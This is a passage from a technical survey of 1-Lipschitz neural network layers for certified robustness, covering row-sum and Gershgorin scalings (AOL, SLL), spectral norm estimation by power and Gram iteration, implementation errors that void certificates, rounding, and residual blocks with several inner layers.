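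The scaling does not make non-orthogonal columns orthogonal. In the extreme case where W has two identical columns of length 1, both row sums are 2 and the scaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0. According to Prach and Lampert, the near-orthogonality comes from training. Overlapping columns make the row sums larger, which shrinks the layer's outputs and makes it harder to separate the classes. Weights with nearly orthogonal columns avoid this and reach a lower training loss, so the optimiser moves towards them.

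### Weighted row sums and the Gershgorin theorem

Araujo and colleagues prove the row-sum choice with a different tool, which also leads to a larger family. The Gershgorin circle theorem locates the eigenvalues of a square matrix M. For each row i, draw a disc centred at the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. To see why, take an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ and let vᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i of the equation Mv = λv gives

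(λ − Mᵢᵢ)vᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼvⱼ.

Dividing by vᵢ leaves factors vⱼ/vᵢ of size at most 1, so |λ − Mᵢᵢ| is at most the radius.

Gershgorin's theorem applies to M = T − A, where T is the diagonal matrix of the row sums tᵢ = Σⱼ|Aᵢⱼ|. The centre of disc i, tᵢ − Aᵢᵢ, equals its radius, the sum of the other |Aᵢⱼ| in the row, so every disc touches zero and extends to the right of it. Since M is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and therefore nonnegative, which means A ⪯ T.

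A change of coordinates makes the argument more flexible. Choose positive numbers q₁, …, qₙ and let Q be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/qᵢ. The matrix QMQ^(-1) has the same eigenvalues as M, but its entries are Mᵢⱼqⱼ/qᵢ. The centres of the discs stay where they were, while the radii change. All the discs stay at or to the right of zero if

tᵢ = Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|qⱼ/qᵢ.

The changed matrix is usually not symmetric, but the argument still holds because M is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues. This is Theorem 3 of Araujo and colleagues. The residual layer with this T is the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), and training adjusts its weights q together with W. Only the ratios between the entries of q matter, and equal entries give the plain row sums.

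For the running example, let r = q₂/q₁. Then

T = diag(4 + r, 1 + 1/r),

and (t₁ − 4)(t₂ − 1) = r · (1/r) = 1. Each value of r gives a point on the curve, and each point on the curve corresponds to some r. AOL's choice has r = 1, and the spectral choice has r ≈ 0.30. At r = 2, T is diag(6, 1.5). Similarly, diag(4, 2.5), which was valid for the earlier matrix with rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) but failed the diagonal dominance test, is the weighted choice with r = 2 for that matrix.

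The four choices and their layers are as follows. The last column gives the diagonal of T in the running example.

| Diagonal entries of T | Linear layer | Residual layer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖² in every position | Spectral normalisation | CPL | 4.30 and 4.30 |
| 1, with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | Residual orthogonal layer (from Theorem 1) | Not applicable |
| Row sums | AOL | Residual AOL (from Theorem 1) | 5 and 2 |
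| Weighted row sums | Weighted AOL (from Theorem 7) | SLL (from Theorem 3) | 4 + r and 1 + 1/r |

### What the absolute values cost

With more than two columns, the weighted row sums may not give any of the best choices of T. Let W have three columns of length 1 whose pairwise inner products are all −0.4, so the angle between any two is about 114 degrees. The eigenvalues of A are 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, so T = 1.4I is enough. But the absolute values in each row of A sum to 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, so AOL uses T = 1.8I. Its linear layer has a Lipschitz constant of √(1.4/1.8), about 0.88, although the guarantee allows 1.

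Adjusting q does not remove this gap. For example, q = (1, 2, 2) gives T = diag(2.6, 1.6, 1.6), where two entries fall below 1.8 but the first rises well above it. For any q, the entry of T for the smallest weight qᵢ is at least 1.8, because both ratios qⱼ/qᵢ in its sum are at least 1.

Row sums depend only on |A|, the matrix of absolute values, so they give the same T whether the inner products are −0.4 or +0.4. With +0.4, the columns point in similar directions and the largest eigenvalue of A is 1.8, so no smaller multiple of the identity would be valid. A formula that ignores the signs therefore cannot go below 1.8I in either case.

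The Perron eigenvalue makes this precise. By Perron's theorem, a symmetric matrix with positive entries has an eigenvector u with positive entries that belongs to its largest eigenvalue ρ. Since qᵢtᵢ is the i-th entry of |A|q,

Σᵢ uᵢqᵢtᵢ = uᵀ|A|q = ρ Σᵢ uᵢqᵢ.

This makes ρ a weighted average of the entries of T. The largest entry of T is therefore at least ρ for any q, and it equals ρ only if all the entries equal ρ, which happens when q = u. In the three-column case, |A| has a Perron eigenvalue of 1.8.

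This problem never arises with two columns. Flipping the sign of a column preserves the spectral norm and reverses the signs of that column's inner products with the others. Two columns have only one inner product between them, so if it is negative, one flip makes it positive. Then |A| = A, and the Perron eigenvalue is ‖W‖². With three columns, each flip reverses the signs of two of the three inner products, so if all three start negative, at least one always remains negative.

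Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, criticise AOL for constraining layers too much in this way. Their alternative, spectral rescaling, takes row sums after multiplying the matrix by itself repeatedly. For k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it sets

tᵢ = (Σⱼ |(Aᵏ)ᵢⱼ|)^(1/k).

The Gershgorin argument shows that Aᵏ ⪯ Tᵏ, and taking k-th roots of positive semidefinite matrices preserves the order, so A ⪯ T. With k = 1 this is AOL. In the three-column case, the entries of T fall from 1.8 to 1.61, 1.50 and 1.45 as k doubles from 1 to 8, and they approach 1.4 as k grows further. The powers of A account for signs because positive and negative products cancel before the formula takes absolute values.

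As k grows, however, T generally approaches the single scale of spectral normalisation. In the two-column example, k = 2 gives about diag(4.69, 2.65), which scales the columns more equally than AOL's diag(5, 2) and leaves the shorter one smaller. Spectral rescaling is therefore a compromise between a tight bound on the norm and separate scales for the columns.

### How close AOL comes to orthogonality

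The points on the curve are all valid, and none is smaller than another in both entries, so choosing between them requires some further criterion. Araujo and colleagues measure how far the scaled matrix is from having orthonormal columns. Let

X = I − T^(-1/2)AT^(-1/2),

which is zero exactly when the columns of WT^(-1/2) are orthonormal. One measure of the distance is the trace of X, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals Σᵢ (1 − Aᵢᵢ/tᵢ). The other is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Their Theorem 2 states that AOL's T minimises both measures among all diagonal T for which T − A is diagonally dominant, provided that W has no zero columns.

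For the trace, the proof is short. Diagonal dominance requires each tᵢ to be at least the i-th row sum, and the trace grows with every tᵢ, so the smallest permitted values are best. For the Frobenius norm, Araujo and colleagues argue that every squared entry of X grows with T. This is wrong for the off-diagonal entries, whose squares are Aᵢⱼ²/(tᵢtⱼ) and shrink as T grows. The theorem holds anyway, because the derivative of the squared norm with respect to tᵢ is

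(2/tᵢ²)(A − AT^(-1)A)ᵢᵢ,

and A ⪯ T ensures that this is never negative. The growth of the diagonal entries of X outweighs the decline of the others.

The two-column example shows that the restriction to diagonally dominant matrices matters. The table compares three points on the curve. Here the trace and the Frobenius norm of X agree, because one of its two eigenvalues is zero. The last column gives the smallest factor by which the residual layer stretches any direction when both neurons are active and σ is ReLU.

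| T | Singular values of WT^(-1/2) | Distance from orthogonality | Smallest stretch, residual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4.30, 4.30), spectral | 1 and 0.40 | 0.838 | 0.68 |
| diag(5, 2), AOL | 1 and 0.55 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| diag(6, 1.5), weighted with r = 2 | 1 and 0.58 | 0.667 | 0.33 |

The choice diag(6, 1.5) is closer to orthogonality than AOL. This is consistent with the theorem because T − A is not diagonally dominant. Its second row has a diagonal entry of 0.5 and an off-diagonal entry of −1. This choice is the best of all valid diagonal matrices for this W. Along the curve, the trace is 2 − 4/(4 + r) − r/(1 + r), which is smallest at r = 2, the value that gives diag(6, 1.5).

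Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the dominance condition may be too strict and propose minimising the trace of T over all valid T instead. This is a semidefinite program when written in terms of the reciprocals 1/tᵢ, since WᵀW ⪯ T is equivalent to WT^(-1)Wᵀ ⪯ I. They consider this impractical for large layers.

They also present Theorem 2 as an explanation of how AOL produces nearly orthogonal weights in training. But the theorem compares different T for one fixed W, so it does not explain how W changes during training. Prach and Lampert's argument is more relevant to that. The distance also concerns the linear layer, and for the residual layer the ranking in the table is reversed. When all neurons are active, a squared singular value μ of WT^(-1/2) becomes a stretch of |1 − 2μ|, which is close to 1 when μ is close to 0 or 1 and is zero at μ = 1/2.

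### What changes when W is trained as well

So far W has been fixed while T varied. During training W changes too, and some of the differences between the choices then disappear.

Take the linear layer with weighted row sums. Multiplying each column wᵢ of W by qᵢ and then applying the plain AOL formula gives the scaled column

qᵢwᵢ / √(Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|qᵢqⱼ) = wᵢ / √(Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|qⱼ/qᵢ),

which is exactly the column that the weighted formula gives. In the example, doubling the second column changes A to rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), so AOL uses T = 6I. The scaled columns are w₁/√6 and 2w₂/√6 = w₂/√1.5, the same as with diag(6, 1.5). Training can therefore reach every weighted linear layer by changing W alone. Araujo and colleagues suggested that a weighted linear layer might improve on AOL, but any improvement would have to come from an easier course of training, as the set of available layers is the same.

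The same holds for SLL with ReLU. Since ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every positive c, the residual layer with any valid T can be rewritten as

h(x) = x − 2Mσ(Mᵀx + c), with M = WT^(-1/2) and c = T^(-1/2)b.

The scaled matrix M of the linear layer thus also determines the residual layer, apart from the bias. With ReLU, an SLL with weights q computes the same function as a residual AOL with columns qᵢwᵢ and biases qᵢbᵢ. Araujo and colleagues expected the extra variables to make the layer more expressive, but their experiments used ReLU, where the variables add no new functions. The equivalence fails with tanh or sigmoid, so q can add new functions there.

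The methods still differ in which matrices M they can produce. Spectral normalisation and CPL can produce every M with a spectral norm of exactly 1, and orthogonal layers only those with MᵀM = I. AOL and SLL produce the matrices for which |MᵀM| has an eigenvector with positive entries and eigenvalue 1. These include every M with orthonormal columns but leave out some matrices of norm 1. For example, with the three columns at 114 degrees, M = W/√1.4 has norm 1, but the eigenvalue of |MᵀM| for the positive eigenvector is 1.8/1.4, or about 1.29. AOL therefore cannot produce this matrix from any W, although spectral normalisation can.

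## Computing the scaling in practice, and errors that void the guarantee

The formulas for T work for any W, so the guarantee depends on the program recomputing T correctly after every change to the weights. If even one entry of T is too small, the layer can expand distances.

### The training loop

The free parameters of an SLL are the matrix W, the biases b and one number aᵢ per neuron, which gives the positive weight qᵢ = exp(aᵢ). One training step works as follows:

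1. Compute A = WᵀW.
2. For every neuron, compute tᵢ = Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ| exp(aⱼ − aᵢ).
3. For each input x in the batch, compute z = Wᵀx + b, divide each σ(zᵢ) by tᵢ, multiply the resulting vector by 2W and subtract it from x.
4. After the last layer, compute the loss and differentiate it with respect to W, a and b, including their effect on T.
5. Update W, a and b with any optimiser and return to step 1.

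AOL has no a, and in step 3 it divides each input coordinate by √tᵢ before multiplying by W.

The derivatives in step 4 have to pass through T because changing one column of W rescales every column that overlaps with it. For example, a linear layer with a single weight w has T = w² and g(x) = wx/√T. For positive w, g(x) equals x, so w has no effect and the correct derivative with respect to w is zero. A program that treated T as a constant would get x/√T and keep adjusting w needlessly. This mistake would slow training but not affect the guarantee, which depends only on the value of T in the forward pass.

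For a dense layer, step 1 takes mn² multiplications, or about half as many using the symmetry of A. Step 3 takes about 2mn per input. Araujo and colleagues trained dense layers with 2,048 features on batches of 256 images. If such a layer has as many neurons as inputs, step 1 takes about 8.6 billion multiplications and step 3 about 2.1 billion for the whole batch. Computing T therefore takes more arithmetic, but it is a single matrix product, which graphics processors compute efficiently. Their largest SLL network took 105 seconds per pass through the training data, versus 163 seconds for a CPL network with the same number of parameters.

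T no longer changes after training, so a linear layer can store WT^(-1/2) as its weight matrix. As Prach and Lampert point out, it then takes no more computation to run than an ordinary layer. A residual layer can store W and 2WT^(-1). Not every 1-Lipschitz layer allows this. Brau and colleagues give the example of SOC, a convolutional layer that uses the matrix exponential and has to evaluate a truncated series for every input.

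A stored T is valid only for the weights it was computed from. Suppose W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its columns are orthogonal, so T = 2I and the scaled matrix has norm 1. If someone later prunes the network by setting the −1 to zero, the spectral norm of W rises from 1.41 to 1.62, and with the old T the layer's Lipschitz constant becomes 1.14.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small kernel at every position of an image, so the matrix W that represents the layer is much larger than the kernel. Prach and Lampert examine a layer with a 3 × 3 kernel, 32 input and 32 output channels, and a 32 × 32 input image. The kernel contains 9,216 weights, but W has 32,768 rows and as many columns, or more than a billion entries. They avoid building W by deriving the row sums of WᵀW from the kernel alone.

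Let K_cd(p) be the weight that connects input channel c to output channel d at offset p. Each column of W belongs to one input channel at one position. Take the column for channel c at position i and the column for channel c′ at position i + s. Their inner product is

R_cc′(s) = Σ_d Σ_p K_cd(p) K_c′d(p + s).

The position i does not appear on the right-hand side, only the offset s between the two positions. Summing absolute values over channels and offsets therefore gives one scale for each input channel:

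t_c = Σ_c′ Σ_s |R_cc′(s)|.

The program computes R by convolving the kernel with itself. For a 3 × 3 kernel, only 25 offsets can give a nonzero value, because kernels placed further apart do not overlap. In the residual layer, the columns of W correspond to neurons, so each channel of neurons has its own scale. For SLL, the terms are also multiplied by q_c′/q_c.

In one dimension, with a single channel and the kernel (2, 1, −1), R is 6 at offset 0, 1 at offsets ±1 and −2 at offsets ±2. The scale is t = 6 + 2 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 12.

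The same t_c works for every image size because a larger image adds positions but no new offsets. Near the edge of an image some offsets are missing, so the true row sums there are smaller and t_c is still large enough. Prach and Lampert prove this for an image with so much padding that every partial overlap with the kernel produces an output. Using less padding discards some of these outputs, which cannot increase the distance between the outputs for two images. The padding values must not depend on the image, since copying a pixel into the margin also copies any change to it. Circular padding, which wraps the image around at its edges, does copy pixels, but a very similar proof covers it.

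Using one scale for all positions makes the bound slightly loose on small images. For the kernel (1, 2), t is 9. The largest squared stretch is 5 for a signal of one number, 7 for two numbers and 8.98 for 32, so the scaled layer's constants are 0.75, 0.88 and 0.999. Ignoring signs also loosens the bound, as it does for dense layers, and this looseness does not disappear on large images. For the kernel (2, 1, −1), t is 12 but the squared stretch never exceeds 10.125 at any length, so the scaled layer's constant stays below 0.92.

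Computing the scaling takes little work. For the layer with 32 channels, convolving the kernel with itself takes about 2.7 million multiplications, compared with 9.4 million for applying the layer to one image.

Reshaping a convolution's kernel into a small matrix, with one row per output channel, can give a norm smaller than the convolution's own, because neighbouring outputs share inputs. Miyato and colleagues used the reshaped matrix's norm as a shortcut for image generation. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) describes it as only a loose proxy for the norm of the convolution. For the kernel (1, 2), the reshaped matrix has norm √5, or about 2.24, while the convolution can stretch long signals by a factor of almost 3. Dividing the kernel by √5 would leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant of up to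 1.34.

### Working with frequencies

With circular padding, the discrete Fourier transform also gives the exact spectral norm of a convolution. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A circular convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the vector of channel values by a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The largest spectral norm among these matrices is the spectral norm of the layer. For the layer above, this replaces one matrix of size 32,768 with 1,024 matrices of size 32.

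Any method for dense layers can then constrain each small matrix. Brau and colleagues explain that converting the constrained matrices back would generally give a kernel as large as the image, so the layer has to keep working with frequencies. Even after training, it needs one Fourier transform and one inverse transform for every input. AOL gives an ordinary small kernel instead.

The exact norm also applies only to circular padding at the given image size. For the kernel (2, 1, −1) and a signal of three numbers, the largest squared stretch is 7 with circular padding but 8 with full zero padding, so scaling a zero-padded layer by the circular value would void the guarantee. The row-sum value of 12 is an upper bound in both cases.

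### The error in the first SLL code

The original SLL experiments contained a fault of this kind. Dividing by qᵢ can make training unstable when qᵢ is close to zero, so the program of Araujo and colleagues added a small constant ε = 10^(-6) to the denominator:

tᵢ = Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ| qⱼ/(qᵢ + ε).

Adding a small constant ε to the denominator, a common precaution, makes every tᵢ too small by a factor of qᵢ/(qᵢ + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁶, this reduces tᵢ by about one part in a million when qᵢ = 1 and by half when qᵢ = ε.

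In the earlier one-neuron example, where the slope for positive inputs is 1 − 8/T, the correct formula gives T = 4 and a slope of −1 for every q, so q should have no effect on this layer. With the added constant and q = ε, T is 2 and the slope is −3, so the layer triples distances between positive inputs. In general the faulty slope is −1 − 2ε/q, whose magnitude grows without bound as q approaches zero. Training could therefore lower the loss by shrinking q, because a larger output range makes the classes easier to separate.

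Kai Hu and his co-authors on another paper about certified robustness discovered the fault, and Araujo and colleagues published an erratum in October 2023. It gives two repairs:

- In surrogate training, the program keeps ε during training but computes T with the exact formula when it evaluates the network. The evaluated network differs slightly from the trained one, but it is 1-Lipschitz.
- Exponential scaling replaces each qᵢ with exp(qᵢ), which is always positive, so the formula needs no added constant. The training loop above uses this version.

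Hu suggested a third repair, which adds ε to both qⱼ and qᵢ. This is valid because it uses the positive weights qᵢ + ε throughout. According to the erratum, this repair gave similar certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lower accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding a small positive constant to tᵢ would also be safe, since a larger T still satisfies the inequality.

Testing the networks with attacks had not exposed the problem. Araujo and colleagues had run AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At radius 1 on CIFAR-10, the largest network still classified 39.4% of the images correctly under attack, which was above the 27.3% that the faulty program certified. With a correct T, the certified share was 21.5% or 20.6%, depending on the repair. An attack contradicts a certificate only if it finds a wrong answer inside the certified radius, so attacks can fail to reveal an invalid proof.

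### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Spectral normalisation and CPL need the spectral norm of W, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies v by WᵀW and rescales it to length 1. This gradually turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ is the estimate. The spectral norm is the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors of length 1, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low, except in the rare case where v already points in the best direction.

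For the two-column example, where WᵀW has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the squared norm is 4.303. Starting from v = (0, 1), power iteration gives successive estimates of 1, 3.5, 4.276 and 4.302. It converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. In exact arithmetic, it never finds the largest singular value if the starting vector is orthogonal to the corresponding direction.

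Delattre and colleagues measured the error on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. Power iteration approached the true norm from below, and some runs needed up to 5,000 iterations to converge fully. For one layer of ResNet18, a trained image classifier, a formula that should give an upper bound returned 2.03 because it relied on power iteration, while a more precise estimate of the norm was 2.05.

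Such small errors compound with depth. If T is 1% too small in a CPL layer, the correction is too large by a factor of 1/0.99, and the layer can have a Lipschitz constant of 2/0.99 − 1, or about 1.02. For a hundred such layers, the product bound is about 7.4. A certified radius of 0.156, computed assuming the network is 1-Lipschitz, would shrink to about 0.021. Linear layers are less sensitive because they divide by √T, so a hundred of them with the same error have a product bound of about 1.65.

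### Gram iteration approaches it from above

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced as an alternative, starts with G = W and repeatedly replaces G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value. After k steps, the largest singular value of G is ‖W‖ raised to the power 2ᵏ. The Frobenius norm of G is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest singular value. Its 2ᵏ-th root is therefore an upper bound on ‖W‖ after every step. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum.

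In the two-column example, the squares of the successive bounds are 5, 4.359 and 4.3035, and the true value is 4.3028. On the random matrices, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps every time.

Each step multiplies whole matrices, whereas a step of power iteration only multiplies matrices by vectors. The entries of G grow so quickly that the program has to rescale G at each step, keep track of the scaling factors and undo the scaling at the end. If it doesn't undo the scaling, the result may not be an upper bound. In 2024, Delattre and colleagues extended the method to other matrix norms. The upper bound holds for any norm that satisfies ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, such as the Frobenius norm.

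For circular convolutions, the program applies Gram iteration to the small matrix at each frequency and takes the largest result. Delattre and colleagues found that computing the singular values exactly for all the convolutional layers of VGG16, another image classifier, took 525 seconds, while Gram iteration took 0.1 seconds and gave the same result to the reported precision. A program can therefore use fast estimates during training and compute a proper upper bound once at the end.

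### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Even when the formula is correct, a mistake elsewhere in the program can void the guarantee. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo, a training method that computes a Lipschitz bound for the whole network and uses it to certify individual predictions. They found three ways to make the code certify predictions that were not robust.

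The most damaging flaw was that the code normalised vectors incorrectly during power iteration, which mattered when weights were small. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST handwritten digits, without any attempt to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The product of the two spectral norms stayed the same, but the code began to report very small Lipschitz constants. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could use this flaw to publish a network with a false claim of robustness that appears to pass the check.

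A separate mistake made the code certify any output in which all the scores were equal, although the gap between the top two scores is then zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of zero, and the code would certify the answer at any radius. The remaining flaw was that, for extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant was rounded to exactly 0, which would mean that the network's output never changes.

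Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. It computes with exact fractions and bounds the norms by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions manageable, it truncates each number to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots by Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x. Starting from 2, the estimates of √2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, each slightly too large. Dafny checked the proof of the program, but the proof assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms.

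The verified bounds were almost as tight as the unverified ones. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, trained to be robust, the new program certified 95.74% of the test outputs at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. The bounds are computed only once per network, which took about 20 minutes for a larger network trained on images of clothing and several hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify. The program handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, so it does not cover the convolutional or residual layers described here.

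### Rounding

Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some rounding problems remain even when the certifier uses exact fractions. Their theorem assumes that the network's scores are exact, but a deployed network computes them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. Brau and colleagues describe this gap between theorems about real numbers and programs that round as a growing concern. They mention LipNeXt, a 2026 design for networks with billions of parameters, which trains in reduced precision to save time. Whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole program, including training.

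The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding an entry of T to this format can lower it by up to about 0.4%. If this happened in each of a hundred CPL layers, the product bound would be about 2.2.

Single precision, with 24 binary digits, is much better in practice, but proving that it is accurate enough is harder. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix whose columns all have the same length, the standard worst-case estimate of the rounding error in a row sum of |WᵀW| is about a quarter of the squared column length. The actual error is usually far smaller because the errors partly cancel, but this cancellation is not guaranteed. In double precision, the same estimate is less than a billionth of the squared column length. A simple precaution is therefore to recompute T in double precision after training and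 increase it by one part in a million, which hardly weakens the layer.

Rounding error in the scores needs a separate allowance. If rounding can change each score by at most η, the gap between the top two scores can be wrong by up to 2η at the original input and by up to another 2η at the perturbed one. Subtracting 4η from the gap before computing the certified radius covers both errors.

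## General skip connections and deeper residual blocks

The residual layer of Theorem 1 passes its input on unchanged and sends the correction back through the same matrix W that feeds the neurons. Blocks in ordinary residual networks are less restricted. Their outgoing weights are independent of their incoming ones, and they usually contain two or more layers. Theorem 4 of Araujo and colleagues drops the first restriction by covering layers of the form

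h(x) = Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b),

where the matrix H is the skip connection and G holds the outgoing weights. Let σ be slope-restricted on [0, 1]. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if there is a non-negative diagonal matrix Λ, called the multiplier, for which this block matrix is positive semidefinite:

| | d | q |
|---|---|---|
| **d** | I − HᵀH | −HᵀG − WΛ |
| **q** | −GᵀH − ΛWᵀ | 2Λ − GᵀG |

The labels show which vector each block multiplies, with d, p = Wᵀd and q defined as in the proof of Theorem 1. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the stacked vector (d, q) gives

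‖d‖² − ‖Hd + Gq‖² − 2(pᵀΛq − qᵀΛq) ≥ 0.

Slope restriction makes the bracket non-negative, so ‖Hd + Gq‖ ≤ ‖d‖. The proof of Theorem 1 used the same ingredients in separate steps and fixed the weight of each neuron's constraint at 1/tᵢ. Here the weights λᵢ are unknowns, and a single larger matrix inequality replaces those steps. This inequality is linear in Λ for given H, G and W, so a solver can search for a suitable Λ.

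### What an exact skip costs

With H = I, the top-left block is zero. If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero block on its diagonal, all other entries in that block's rows and columns must also be zero. To see why, let M be the top-right block and N the bottom-right block. For any vectors u and v and any number s, multiplying the matrix on both sides by (su, v) gives 2s·uᵀMv + vᵀNv. If uᵀMv were not zero, a large s of the opposite sign would make this negative, which is impossible for a positive semidefinite matrix.

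So −G − WΛ = 0, which gives G = −WΛ, and the only remaining condition is ΛWᵀWΛ ⪯ 2Λ. If every λᵢ is positive, setting T = 2Λ^(-1) turns this condition into WᵀW ⪯ T and gives G = −2WT^(-1), which is Theorem 1 again. With an exact identity skip, W and Λ therefore fully determine the outgoing weights G.

A better proof would not remove this restriction in general. Take a layer with one ReLU neuron that reads the first coordinate and writes to the second:

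h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − εσ(x₁)).

For positive x₁ this is a shear, and every shear stretches some direction. At ε = 0.1 the Lipschitz constant is already 1.05.

Shrinking the skip restores some freedom. Let H = ηI with η between 0 and 1, and write G = −ηWΛ + E, so that E measures how far the outgoing weights depart from the tied ones. The condition of Theorem 4 then becomes

EᵀE ⪯ (1 − η²)(2Λ − ΛWᵀWΛ).

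As η approaches 1, the allowed size of E shrinks to zero. With η = 0.9, the inequality certifies the shear layer (0.9x₁, 0.9x₂ − εσ(x₁)) up to ε = 0.19, using Λ = 0.19. This is also the largest ε for which the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

Stacking many such layers shrinks a signal that travels only along the skips, to 0.35 of its original size after ten layers with η = 0.9. The alternative is to keep H = I and allow each layer a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This is the same layer multiplied by a constant, and the product bound for ten of them is 2.87. Setting H = 0 gives a network without a skip, which the next section covers.

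### Several layers inside one block

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, argue that a single inner layer makes a residual block less expressive than the deeper blocks that made residual networks successful. They consider a block with N inner layers:

w₁ = σ(C₁x + b₁), w₂ = σ(C₂w₁ + b₂), …, h(x) = Hx + Gw_N.

C₁ takes the place of Wᵀ. Each inner layer has its own slope constraint and its own multiplier Λⱼ. Let qⱼ be the change in the output of inner layer j. Adding up all the constraints, as in Theorem 4, gives a sufficient condition for the block to be 1-Lipschitz. For N = 3, this matrix must be positive semidefinite:

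| | d | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | I − HᵀH | −C₁ᵀΛ₁ | 0 | −HᵀG |
| **q₁** | −Λ₁C₁ | 2Λ₁ | −C₂ᵀΛ₂ | 0 |
| **q₂** | 0 | −Λ₂C₂ | 2Λ₂ | −C₃ᵀΛ₃ |
| **q₃** | −GᵀH | 0 | −Λ₃C₃ | 2Λ₃ − GᵀG |

For a Lipschitz bound of r instead of 1, the top-left block becomes r²I − HᵀH. Most of the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal or next to it, because each constraint links only neighbouring layers. The skip connection adds the blocks in the two far corners, which link the input directly to the last inner layer. This pattern is called cyclic tridiagonal. The condition also extends to activations with other slope ranges, such as GELU, whose slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. If the slope lies between α and β, the blocks containing CⱼᵀΛⱼ or ΛⱼCⱼ gain a factor of α + β, and the diagonal block before layer j gains the term 2αβCⱼᵀΛⱼCⱼ.

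When H = I and the bound is still 1, the top-left block is again zero, so the rest of its row must also be zero. With a single inner layer, −HᵀG and −C₁ᵀΛ₁ are in the same position and can cancel, which gives Theorem 1. With two or more inner layers, they are in different positions, so each must be zero. This forces G = 0 and reduces the block to h(x) = x, so the identity is the only deep block with an exact skip that the inequality can certify as 1-Lipschitz.

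Here, unlike in the shear example, part of the restriction comes from the proof. Take one number as input, two inner ReLU layers with weight 1 and no bias, and G = −1. Then

h(x) = x − ReLU(ReLU(x)) = min(x, 0),

which is 1-Lipschitz, although the inequality rejects it. Expanding the squared change in the output produces the product d·q₂, but the slope constraints contain only the products d·q₁ and q₁·q₂, so nothing can offset it. When the skip is smaller than 1, the term (1 − η²)d² is left over and can absorb part of the product. A deep residual block therefore needs a shrunken skip or a Lipschitz bound above 1, and the remaining problem is to find weights that satisfy the inequality without a solver.

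### Gershgorin bounds on the whole block matrix

In the Gershgorin paper, Juston and colleagues apply the circle theorem directly to the block matrix. They treat H and G as diagonal, with entries hᵢ and gᵢ, and require every disc to lie on the permitted side of zero. For ReLU, the absolute values in each row of each Cⱼ must then sum to less than 2. Working backwards from the last inner layer, one computes a multiplier for every neuron that is just large enough for its row. In the last inner layer, for example, the multiplier of neuron i is at least

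(gᵢ² + |hᵢgᵢ|)/(2 − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the absolute sum of row i of C_N. The input rows then limit the weights of the first inner layer. The weight from input i to neuron j can be at most

(1 − hᵢ² − |hᵢgᵢ|)/(d₁λ₁ⱼ),

where d₁ is the number of neurons in that layer and λ₁ⱼ is the multiplier of neuron j. When hᵢ = 1 the numerator is −|gᵢ|, so gᵢ and the weights from that input must be zero. This agrees with the argument above.

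All of this takes only additions and divisions, but Juston and colleagues found that the bounds constrain the network too much, suppressing the non-linear part so that the network behaves almost like a linear map.

This is because the row sums use absolute values, so they are the same whether the correction opposes the skip or reinforces it. A bound that covers one case must therefore cover the other. For a block with one input and one output, the bound is no tighter than the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the skip and the correction. SLL also uses the Gershgorin theorem, but applies it to T − WᵀW, after the correction and the exact skip have cancelled.

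The table shows the loss for h(x) = ηx − κReLU(x), where the correction opposes the skip. This function can be written with one or two inner ReLU layers, where κ is the product of the weights along the correction. Each entry is the largest κ permitted, and the last two columns are for two inner layers. For two inner layers, the full inequality certifies κ up to 4η(1 − η²) at the values of η in the table.

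| Skip η | True limit | Full inequality, one inner layer | Full inequality, two inner layers | Gershgorin bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
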